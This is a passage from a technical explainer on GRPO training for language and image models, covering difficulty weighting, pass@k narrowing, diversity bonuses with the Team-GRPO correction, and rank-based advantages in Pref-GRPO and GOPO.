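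Concentrating effort on problems the policy solves about half the time makes sense if the aim is a higher average success rate. A small rise in the log-odds improves the success rate most at 50%, which is why the pressure without the division by the standard deviation is p(1 − p). The concentration becomes a distortion if the developer cares more about problems the policy hardly ever solves, such as finding a proof that it could then reuse. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't include how much each problem matters, so GRPO's formula determines the weighting by default.

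Even for average accuracy, problems of medium difficulty today may not be the best ones to collect. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared training on easy, medium, hard and randomly chosen examples. Training on the 10% that the base model failed most often brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3 to 15% for easy examples. They attribute this to the policy giving both right and wrong answers to the hard examples throughout training, whereas it soon solved the easy ones every time. This result is compatible with a natural curriculum, since a hard problem can become a medium one as training proceeds. But filtering out hard problems at the start could remove those that would become most useful later.

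Training on easy problems can be enough to improve some models on harder ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on different sets of problems, grade-school questions produced the best final performance under one prompt format and nearly doubled accuracy on harder tests. They think this training mostly reinforced reasoning the model could already do, since it had answered well without that format before training.

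### Does this training narrow what a model can solve?

A higher average success rate can hide a loss. Suppose a base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 31% | 48% |
| Chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts | 99% | 23% |

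Pass@k is the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, because a model that occasionally solves a problem is more likely to get it right at least once in 256 attempts than a model that almost never solves it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during training with right-or-wrong rewards. It also finds that the base model could already produce the reasoning that the trained model uses, but that training on a stronger model's answers could teach new kinds of reasoning.

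GRPO's weighting could contribute to the narrowing. A problem the policy solves 2% of the time has little influence on the updates, so changes made for problems of middling difficulty could easily lower its success rate. But six popular training algorithms gave similar results in that study, which suggests that the exact weighting isn't the main cause. All such methods can reinforce a right answer only after the policy produces one.

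A high pass@k can also reflect lucky guesses, since a model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, even when it is rare at first. Some of the apparent narrowing could therefore be a loss of lucky guesses. The theorem is about how often a model reasons correctly, and doesn't show that training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

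The knapsack experiments show why this is hard to settle. Of the problems with no right answers at first, 47% remained unsolved after training with GRPO and 43% after training with the knapsack method, so the trained models solved more than half of them at least sometimes. But the researchers identified the unsolved problems from a limited number of samples, and the base model might have solved many of them in a few hundred attempts.

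*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. The gradient of the logarithmic objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. The objective therefore rewards keeping rare solutions as well as making common ones more reliable, but there is still nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong.

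## Rewards that depend on the group: when GRPO becomes a contest between samples

Training for accuracy can make a model lose its rarer solutions, and a similar loss of variety happens with requests that have no single right answer. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B four times for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. When they trained a smaller Llama model with GRPO on quality alone, the number of distinct answers it gave in ten attempts fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

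One remedy is to reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, but then each reward depends on the whole group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean from such rewards reduces noise but also turns training into a contest, in which an answer loses credit for raising the rewards of the others.

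### Losing variety without a contest

Ordinary GRPO can lose variety even though its samples don't compete in this way. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the loss to two causes. A right-or-wrong reward gives every correct solution the same advantage, so a policy that always uses one method scores as well as one that uses twenty. Random sampling then favours whichever method is already common.

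Suppose a policy uses one correct method 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. A group of eight contains 3.2 copies of the first on average and 0.8 of the second. Each copy gets the same reinforcement, so the common method gets four times as much in total. Lochab and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that the ratio between the two grows on average, and grows faster as the gap widens. In their simulations, even a policy that started with equal probabilities collapsed onto whichever correct answer happened to come up more often. A method used 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so it rarely gets any reinforcement.

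*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that as training narrows a model to a few answers on questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions also become less varied.

Several methods try to prevent this by comparing the answers in a group. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* penalises answers that repeat within a batch. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) computes rewards over the whole group, with a penalty for common answers. DARLING, proposed by Li and colleagues, multiplies an answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

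### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

As Lambert showed, subtracting the group mean doesn't change the average direction of the update when each reward depends on one answer only. The other samples' rewards then don't depend on the answer being scored, so subtracting them favours no answer on average. The mean also includes the answer's own reward, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that this shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of samples in the group.

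Experiments support this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the group mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, training only reinforced right answers, and with a constant of 1 it only penalized wrong ones. Both versions reached about the same accuracy on science questions as standard GRPO.

The argument fails when the reward includes a diversity bonus. An answer that differs from the others raises their rewards as well as its own, because they also differ from it. This raises the mean that GRPO subtracts, so the answer loses credit for the variety it added to the group.

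### Two samples

With only two samples, the loss of credit is complete. Gao and colleagues use a reward similar to DARLING's:

r = q × (1 + λ × D)

Here q is the quality of an answer, D is its average distance from the other answers in the group, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 2, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives these advantages:

| Qualities of the two answers | Distance | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
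|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

Two different good answers receive three times the reward of two copies of one good answer, but all four advantages are zero, so training doesn't push the policy towards the varied pair.

The last two rows, where the qualities differ, are worse. If the answers are far apart, the bonus triples the push towards the better one, so it discourages the weaker answer in the pairs that have some variety. Raising λ strengthens that push. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it makes the advantages +1 and −1 in both rows.

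### The alpha identity

For groups of any size, Gao and colleagues separate two effects of an answer y:

own(y) = the reward that y can expect for itself

ext(y) = the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is in their group

Economists call the second effect an externality. The reward has to treat the other answers symmetrically, so that their order doesn't matter. The average update then has the form

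change in θ ∝ average of [own(y) + α × ext(y)] × ∇_θ log π_θ(y)

and different training methods differ only in α, apart from the size of the step.

The value of α for GRPO follows from how it computes the advantage. Subtracting the mean of the whole group is the same as subtracting the mean of the other K − 1 rewards and then multiplying the result by (K − 1)/K. When y is in the group, the other rewards add up to ext(y) on average, so their mean is ext(y)/(K − 1) on average. GRPO subtracts this mean, so α is −1/(K − 1).

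REINFORCE, the policy gradient with no group baseline, uses only the answer's own reward, so its α is 0. The true gradient of the group's average reward also includes the answer's effect on the other answers' rewards, so its α is +1.

With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same whatever y is, so it drops out and α makes no difference. With a diversity bonus it makes a large difference. The distance between two answers counts equally in both their rewards, so if an answer gains 1 by being different, the others gain 1 between them:

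| | α | Weight at K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | −1/(K − 1) | 0 | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| Share of the true weight left under GRPO | | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |

The general formula for the last row is (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)), which stays below one half for any group size K. Anschel and colleagues' method uses 32 samples and keeps 15/31 of its penalty for common answers. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to REINFORCE, which gives the bonus only half its true weight. If a bonus depends on three answers at a time, GRPO keeps less than a third of its true weight.

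When every sample in a group receives the same score, each reward equals the group mean, so the score cancels out. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) proved this in *Sample What You Say*, when they tried to train a model to produce answers in set proportions.

### Relative payoffs and spite

The identity also describes a game in which each sample is a player whose payoff is its own reward minus the mean reward of the others. These payoffs always add up to zero, so one player can gain only if others lose. GRPO's average update is the one that players sharing a single policy would make to improve their individual payoffs.

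Gao and colleagues connect this to biology, where Schaffer showed in 1988 that selection in a finite population depends on relative payoff, which can favour spite. Suppose an animal can give up 1 unit of food to destroy 2 units belonging to others. With one rival, it ends up 1 unit ahead. With 100 rivals, it lowers their average by only 0.02 units and falls behind. GRPO's negative α shrinks with group size for the same reason.

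"Spite" here refers to a minus sign in the update, which makes an answer less likely to the extent that its presence raises the other answers' rewards. With a diversity bonus, unusual answers have this effect. Sampled answers can't change one another, so this is unlike the sabotage that Lazear studied among workers.

### The Team-GRPO correction

Gao and colleagues propose a replacement, Team-GRPO, that credits each answer with what it adds to the group. Let R(G) be the total reward of the group, and let R(G without k) be the total after removing answer k and recomputing the remaining rewards as if k had never been there. The new advantage is

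A_k = R(G) − K/(K − 1) × R(G without k)

This equals K times the change that answer k makes to the group's mean reward. The subtracted part doesn't depend on answer k, so it reduces noise without changing the average update, which follows the true gradient.

Suppose a group has two copies of answer A and one of answer B, all with a quality of 0.8, and λ is again 2:

| | Reward | GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
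|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 1.6 | −0.27 | −1.6 |
| B | 2.4 | +0.53 | +3.2 |

The total reward is 5.6. Removing B leaves two identical answers worth 1.6 together, and 5.6 − 1.5 × 1.6 = 3.2. Both methods favour B, but Team-GRPO's advantages are six times as large as GRPO's. A factor of 1.5 is only scale, since it would also apply to a difference in quality alone. The remaining factor of four restores the bonus to its full weight, because GRPO keeps only a quarter of it in groups of three.

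When K is 2, removing one answer leaves only one, so there is no distance to measure. Team-GRPO instead subtracts an estimate of the total, based on the remaining answer and on other prompts. In the first table, two different good answers earn 4.8 together and two copies earn 1.6. If the estimate were 3.2 in both cases, the different answers would get +1.6 each and the copies −1.6 each.

For bonuses based on pairs, the correction needs only a little extra arithmetic on distances already used in the reward. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the correction needs K more judgments per group. The corrected updates are also noisier. In one exact calculation, their variance at the same scale was 5.3 times that of a comparable group baseline when K was 3, and between 1.1 and 2.1 times in larger groups. A developer can reduce this noise by using more prompts per step, but more prompts would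 not reduce GRPO's bias.

The idea of crediting each member with its marginal contribution comes from research on teams of cooperating programs, and other methods for language models had already used versions of it. *SetPO* (2026) credits each answer with its contribution to the group's diversity. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) corrects the baseline for training that rewards the best of K answers, where one answer's reward can also affect the scores of the others. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of answers by multiplying their average reward by the diversity of their strategies. This method also follows the true gradient, but it must draw more samples than each set contains.

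### Where training ends up

The identity predicts not only the direction of an update but, for simple rewards, the final policy. To test this, Gao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose one of four options by letter. The options were worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and an answer also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other samples that chose a different option. The predicted end points are below, with the average reward each would earn:

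| | Best option | Second | Third | Fourth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 | 1.23 |
| REINFORCE | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO, any K | 53.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 3.7% | 1.32 |

After 500 training steps, the probabilities in every run were very close to these figures. Across all 12 runs with an exact prediction, including runs with other bonus sizes, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities of the four options added up to at most 1.8 percentage points. With two samples, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when the bonus was five times as large.

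### Matching public opinion

A more practical test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and its answers were meant to vary as much as people's do. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 32,372 question-country pairs and tested it on 1,154 more, drawn from 510 questions it hadn't seen.

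Each answer's reward was twice the share of real respondents who gave it, minus the share of the other samples that gave it. With two samples, the penalty for agreeing is the same for both and cancels. GRPO then compares only how popular the two answers are among the real respondents, so training should converge on the majority answer.

That is what happened. The error below is the sum of the squared differences between the model's distribution and the human one, after 200 steps with 256 samples each:

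| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | same average update | same average update |
| Witness advantage, minus the group mean | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO, scoring pairs | can't run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The model did far worse after GRPO with two samples than with no training. On about 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Dividing by the standard deviation gave a similar error, 0.508.

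Arabi and colleagues' witness advantage rewards an answer by twice the difference between its target share and its share among the other samples. Before Gao and colleagues' paper, they proved that subtracting the group mean adds a push towards fewer outcomes, with a weight of 1/K. This moves the end point only slightly in their groups of 64, and training still improved a small Qwen model. When told to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after.

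These results weaken the case against GRPO somewhat. The witness advantage is Gao and colleagues' reward with the penalty for repeated answers doubled, and at K = 8 GRPO trained on it did as well as Team-GRPO. Much of GRPO's error of 0.179 at that group size therefore comes from a penalty that was too weak for the method. But no penalty of this kind can prevent the collapse at K = 2.

### Variety in open-ended answers

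Gao and colleagues also trained the model on 4,000 real user prompts, using the quality-and-distance reward with λ at 2. They tested it on 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that samples ten answers to each prompt and counts how many are really different. Its utility score adds up the quality of the new answers, with later ones counting for less. The figures are averages over three runs of 150 steps:

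| | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The model trained with GRPO on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten attempts when asked for a random prime number below 50. The model trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes.

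Team-GRPO made the model's answers only slightly more varied than before training. Its main advantage is that it raised quality without reducing variety. Individual answers were still lower in quality than GRPO's, by 0.53 points at K = 2 and 0.37 at K = 8. A developer whose users read only one answer might reasonably prefer GRPO, and would have little reason to add a diversity bonus.

A larger bonus made GRPO's collapse worse when K was 2, as the two-sample formula predicts. With a small bonus (λ = 0.25), the number of distinct answers was nearly the same under GRPO (3.10) and Team-GRPO (3.18). When λ rose to 2, it fell to 2.65 under GRPO and rose to 4.56 under Team-GRPO.

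GRPO had also moved the model further from its starting point, which alone could explain some of the lost variety. But at equal KL divergence from the original model, Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 in utility and 1.12 distinct answers for K = 2. The reward model used in training came from the same family as the benchmark's scorer, so Gao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge answers to 100 of the prompts. By its count, GRPO gave 2.27 distinct answers at K = 2 and Team-GRPO gave 4.36.

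### When a bigger bonus is enough

If the bonus is symmetric, so that each pair of answers adds the same amount to both rewards, a developer can keep GRPO and multiply the bonus by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size. The multiplier is 3 for groups of four and about 2.3 for groups of eight. In the four-option experiment, tripling the bonus with groups of four made GRPO end at the same point as Team-GRPO. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the formula divides by zero.

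The correction is harder when the bonus is quality multiplied by distance. If two answers have quality 0.9 and 0.7, the better one receives a larger bonus for the same distance between them. Part of the bonus acts as a transfer from the worse answer to the better one. This transfer doesn't change the total reward, so it doesn't affect the true gradient, but it does affect GRPO's update. Enlarging the bonus also enlarges the transfer.

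Gao and colleagues prove that in general no multiplier makes GRPO match the true gradient for rewards that depend on the group, though a multiplier can bring it close in practice. In exact calculations with graded quality and distance, the best multiplier they tried raised GRPO's group reward from 61% to 89% of Team-GRPO's at K = 4 and from 70% to 96% at K = 8. At K = 2, GRPO with the best multiplier reached only 11%.

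### How far the claim reaches

GRPO isn't a contest of this kind when it trains on right-or-wrong rewards, or on a reward model that scores each answer separately. The model's answers can still become less varied, but for the reasons that Lochab and colleagues describe. In these cases, Team-GRPO would give the same advantages as an ordinary leave-one-out baseline.

The damage GRPO does with group-dependent rewards varies a great deal. If the samples that solve a problem split a fixed prize, GRPO's predicted end point is as good as Team-GRPO's, because reaching a right answer also helps a sample beat the others. Win rates within a group are another exception to the damage, since their sum is fixed and GRPO amplifies them slightly. When the reward is correctness times the number of strategies in the group, GRPO does worse as the group grows, falling from 67% of Team-GRPO's group reward at K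 = 2 to 44% at K = 8.

DARLING's results also show that the contest doesn't always reduce variety. Li and colleagues trained with the group mean subtracted and eight samples per prompt, the setup criticised on the basis of the identity. The number of distinct answers rose from 5.28 to 5.49 for their 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.95 to 4.26 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Quality scores also rose.

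This is consistent with the identity, under which GRPO weakens such a bonus at K = 8 but doesn't remove it. DARLING's bonus is also stronger than the one Gao and colleagues tested. An answer that means the same as every other answer in its group gets no reward under DARLING, but keeps a third of the maximum under their formula with λ at 2. DARLING also judges differences with a trained classifier, not a distance measure. Still, the results suggest that a developer with groups of eight and a strong bonus can get useful variety from plain GRPO.

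Such rewards are still used. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train one model to write short prompts intended to make a second, fixed model more creative. On NoveltyBench, an average of 22.8 out of 64 responses were novel, good and distinct, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the responding model directly. Albalak and colleagues attribute the gap to the direct methods reinforcing particular responses.

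The identity suggests another possible reason for the gap. Each prompt in their method produces several responses, and the variety among them counts toward that prompt's own reward, so subtracting the group mean does not remove it. In the direct methods, variety exists only between competing samples. Their method also rewards a prompt when its responses differ from those of other prompts, and GRPO would weaken that part of the reward. Nobody has yet tested how much of the gap this explains.

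The right α also depends on what a developer wants the bonus to do. An α of +1 suits a developer who cares about the whole set of answers, which is what the benchmarks for these methods score. An α of 0 would credit each answer for being different while holding the others fixed, and Gao and colleagues give an unbiased method for that too. It's hard to think of a use for a diversity bonus that needs a negative α.

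The mathematics is fairly easy to check, and Gao and colleagues confirmed it by enumerating every possible group for small sets of answers. The evidence from language models is narrower, because every training run used the same 9-billion-parameter model and trained only a small set of added parameters, for at most 500 steps. The paper is a preprint from November 2026 and seems to have no published replies or independent replications yet. Arabi and colleagues' earlier proof supports one special case. Poly-EPO, which Orney and colleagues derived separately, reached almost the same error as Team-GRPO on the opinion surveys, but Gao and colleagues ran that comparison themselves.

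## Replacing scores with ranks in image and text training

Some developers deliberately make samples compete by discarding the scores that a reward model gives to a group of outputs and rewarding each output by its rank instead. Adding a diversity bonus to GRPO also creates a contest between samples, but unintentionally.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with an image generator in *Pref-GRPO*, and Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried it with language models in *GOPO*. Both report better results than with GRPO, but their explanations conflict. Wang and colleagues blame GRPO for turning tiny differences in score into large advantages, while Choi and colleagues present it as a strength of their method that tiny differences count.

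### How a tiny gap becomes a large advantage

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a model that makes pictures by removing random noise step by step. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model generated eight images from the same starting noise, with fresh randomness added along the way so the images differed. A reward model scored each image, and GRPO turned the scores into advantages.

The scores rose throughout training, but the pictures got worse. With the HPSv2 reward model, image quality began to collapse at around step 160 and the colours became heavily oversaturated. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Combining HPSv2's score with a score for how well the image matched the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

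Wang and colleagues trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. Eight images generated from the same prompt often look alike, so the reward model gives them nearly the same score and the standard deviation is tiny. Halving the standard deviation doubles the advantage for a given gap in scores. They call this an "illusory advantage", a large advantage that reflects hardly any difference in quality. If the reward model slightly favours dark pictures, that bias can then affect training as much as a real improvement would.

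HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training on them failed sooner. This fits the diagnosis but isn't strong evidence for it, because the two reward models probably also differ in which faults they fail to detect.

### Two rules for rewarding rank

In Pref-GRPO, a judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

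Here G is the number of images. Pref-GRPO then subtracts the mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with scores.

Choi and colleagues keep the reward model but use only the order of its scores. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), gives the best answer an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them:

A_i = 2 − 4 × (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1)

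Here is what each rule does with two groups of four. In one the scores are nearly tied, and in the other a single output is far ahead:

| | Scores 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | Scores 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the mean | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | −0.07, −0.06, −0.05, +0.18 |
| GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.67, −0.58, −0.48, +1.73 |
| Win rate | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
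| Pref-GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| GOPO | −2, −0.67, +0.67, +2 | −2, −0.67, +0.67, +2 |

Ranking also amplifies near ties. It gives both groups the same advantages, although the best output leads by 0.001 in one and by 0.23 in the other. In the nearly tied group, Pref-GRPO and GRPO give identical advantages because the scores happen to be evenly spaced.

This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation that win rates help because they spread from 0 to 1 and so have a larger variance than clustered scores. Pref-GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also larger, so the difference cancels. Only the rule in the top row, which subtracts the mean without dividing, gives the nearly tied group a weak push.

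Ranking changes how outliers are treated. In the second group, GRPO makes the output with 0.95 more likely and the other three less likely. Ranking also makes the output with 0.72 more likely, although its score is below average. This misdirects some of the training if the top-scoring output really is much better, but it limits the damage if that output scored 0.95 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

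In a group of eight images, GRPO can give a lone outlier an advantage of up to 2.65. Under Pref-GRPO, an image that wins all its comparisons gets only 1.53 if the comparisons are consistent. This lower cap might explain why ranking helped with the dark images, but Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

When the comparisons are consistent, GOPO's advantages equal Pref-GRPO's multiplied by a constant, about 1.49 for groups of four and 1.31 for groups of eight. The two papers therefore use almost the same rule, even though they disagree about near ties.

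### What ranking alone contributed

Pref-GRPO changed the judge as well as the signal. Its judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares two images directly and writes out its reasoning before choosing. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. An image "won" a comparison if its score was higher, so only the signal changed.

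They tested the results on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image shows what the prompt asked for. They also used GenEval, an older test of things like object counts, colours and positions:

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
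| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beats training on scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Ranking alone accounts for 0.70 of those points, or about 12%. On GenEval, it accounts for about 26% of the lead. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. The untrained model scores 61.30 in one of their comparisons and 60.97 in another, so a gain of 0.70 is only about twice the difference between two measurements of the same model.

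Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ranking is the key stabilising factor. Their evidence is a set of example images, which darken much less when the model is trained on score-based win rates than when it is trained on the scores themselves. These examples matter because the numbers in the table don't capture the problem. The model trained on UnifiedReward's scores beats the untrained model on every measure, including the aesthetic score, even though its pictures turned dark. A simple measurement of brightness over many prompts would have been more convincing.

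The other 5.14 points came with the pairwise judge. The largest gains were in text rendering (34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). Grammar, which includes negation and pronoun reference, improved by less than a point. Comparing images side by side may make small errors easier to detect, but a judge that reasons before answering might also detect them when scoring one image at a time. Having UnifiedReward-Think score single images would help separate these explanations.

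The comparisons also take more time. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and a group of 16 needs 120 instead of 16. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, this raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step for groups of eight and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16. The increase is manageable at these sizes, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

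Some judges also change their verdicts when the images swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B did so on 54.7% of pairs. If each pair were judged once in random order, this alone would make about 27% of the verdicts wrong. Wang and colleagues tested Pref-GRPO with 10% of the verdicts flipped at random and still got 67.92 on UniGenBench, but they didn't test an error rate close to 27%. *Think Before You Score* instead uses comparisons to train the reward model, which then scores images one at a time.

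### GOPO's results with language models

Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their scores is more reliable than the gaps between them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts (TL;DR), to chat (UltraChat) and to follow instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

GPT-5 then compared answers from models trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. It chose a winner on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority decided. The figures below combine the reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are:

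| Model | Task | GOPO's average win rate | Range | At the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 55% | 51–62% | 56% |
| 1.7B | Chat | 51% | 47–57% | 52% |
| 4B | Summaries | 53% | 46–60% | 51% |
| 4B | Chat | 53% | 47–60% | 54% |
| 8B | Summaries | 57% | 52–61% | 56% |
| 8B | Chat | 53% | 46–59% | 57% |

GOPO usually wins, but not by much, and some individual results favour GRPO, so Choi and colleagues' claim that a GOPO model is "guaranteed to either tie or win" whenever training stops is too strong. With the 4B model on summaries, GOPO won about 56% of comparisons over the first four checkpoints and only 50% over the last three, as would happen if GOPO learned faster and GRPO then caught up. With the 8B model on chat, however, GOPO did best near the end.

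IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas. The 1.7B model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint at each temperature, and it came earlier in training.

Choi and colleagues also claim that GOPO trains twice as fast as GRPO. They measured how many steps GOPO took to match GRPO's best average reward-model score on prompts held out from training. The 8B model on summaries took 100 of 200 steps, and the 1.7B model took 250 of 500. The 8B model on chat took 125 of 200, which is closer to 1.6 times as fast.

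A reward model's score can rise while quality falls, as it did with the dark images, so this comparison needs an outside check. When Choi and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, it chose the early GOPO checkpoints over the final GRPO models 50 to 53% of the time, so the two were about equally good by its judgment.

### Larger steps

GOPO might be faster partly because its advantages are larger. GRPO's always have a mean square of 1, while GOPO's have a mean square of

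4 × (G + 1) / (3 × (G − 1))

This is about 1.71 for groups of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the square of the gradient's random part grows by the same factor. They also note that larger gradients move the model away from its starting point faster. In their measurements, GOPO's KL divergence rises more steeply than GRPO's.

The experiments don't control for this. Choi and colleagues describe a single learning rate and compare the methods after equal numbers of steps. They use a KL limit only to decide how long to train the larger models. They stop training the GOPO model when it reaches the KL divergence that the 1.7B model reached after 500 steps, and they stop the GRPO model at the same step, regardless of its KL divergence.

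It's hard to know how much of the speed comes from the larger advantages. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel much of the difference. Even then, the KL penalty would be weaker relative to the larger advantages, roughly as if the developer had cut its coefficient β by a quarter.

Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would make the comparison fairer, as would comparing models at equal KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues did for Team-GRPO. The closest existing test is Wang and colleagues' control, whose advantages match GRPO's in overall size and, when no scores tie, have the same even spacing as GOPO's. It gained only 0.70 points. That experiment used images and a different reward model, so language models might benefit more.

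### When a near tie deserves a full push

Choi and colleagues say that they amplify "small but reliable ordinal differences", while Wang and colleagues worry about differences that mean nothing. Both could be right about their own reward models. The DARLING paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues offers a way to tell the cases apart by treating each score as a true value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation then helps when the noise is small compared with the real differences between answers, and does harm when it is larger.

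Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.001 on another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on both. If the values and noise are normally distributed, the reward model orders two answers correctly about 97% of the time on the first prompt and 53% on the second. GRPO and the ranking rules update the model equally strongly on both. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, the reward model would also order answers correctly about 97% of the time on the second prompt, and the small differences there would be real.

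So the reliability of a reward model's order depends on how large the gaps between scores are compared with the noise, and ranking discards those gaps. Mistakes in the order reverse the direction of training. *GRRM* (2026), which trains models to translate, makes this point about GRPO. In the nearly tied group above, an error of 0.004 in the lowest score would move that output from the bottom of the group to the top.

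Random errors do less harm than consistent ones because they partly cancel out over thousands of groups. This may be why Pref-GRPO lost only 1.5 points when 10% of the verdicts were flipped. A reward model that consistently favours darker pictures, even slightly, keeps pushing the generator towards darker pictures, and ranking the images by its scores preserves that bias.

Even a reliable difference in scores may be too small to justify a full-sized training update. Ranking scores and dividing them by their standard deviation both let a trivial difference on one prompt count as much as a serious one on another, much as DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

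The alternative is to subtract the mean without dividing. Li and colleagues tried this with a Llama model and a reward model trained on comparisons, a setup close to GOPO's intended setting. The Llama model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat answers, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a test of creative writing. The change made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Part I* (2025) similarly found that dropping the division made training more stable when the rewards were tightly clustered, as they are on easy problems, and had little effect when they were spread out.

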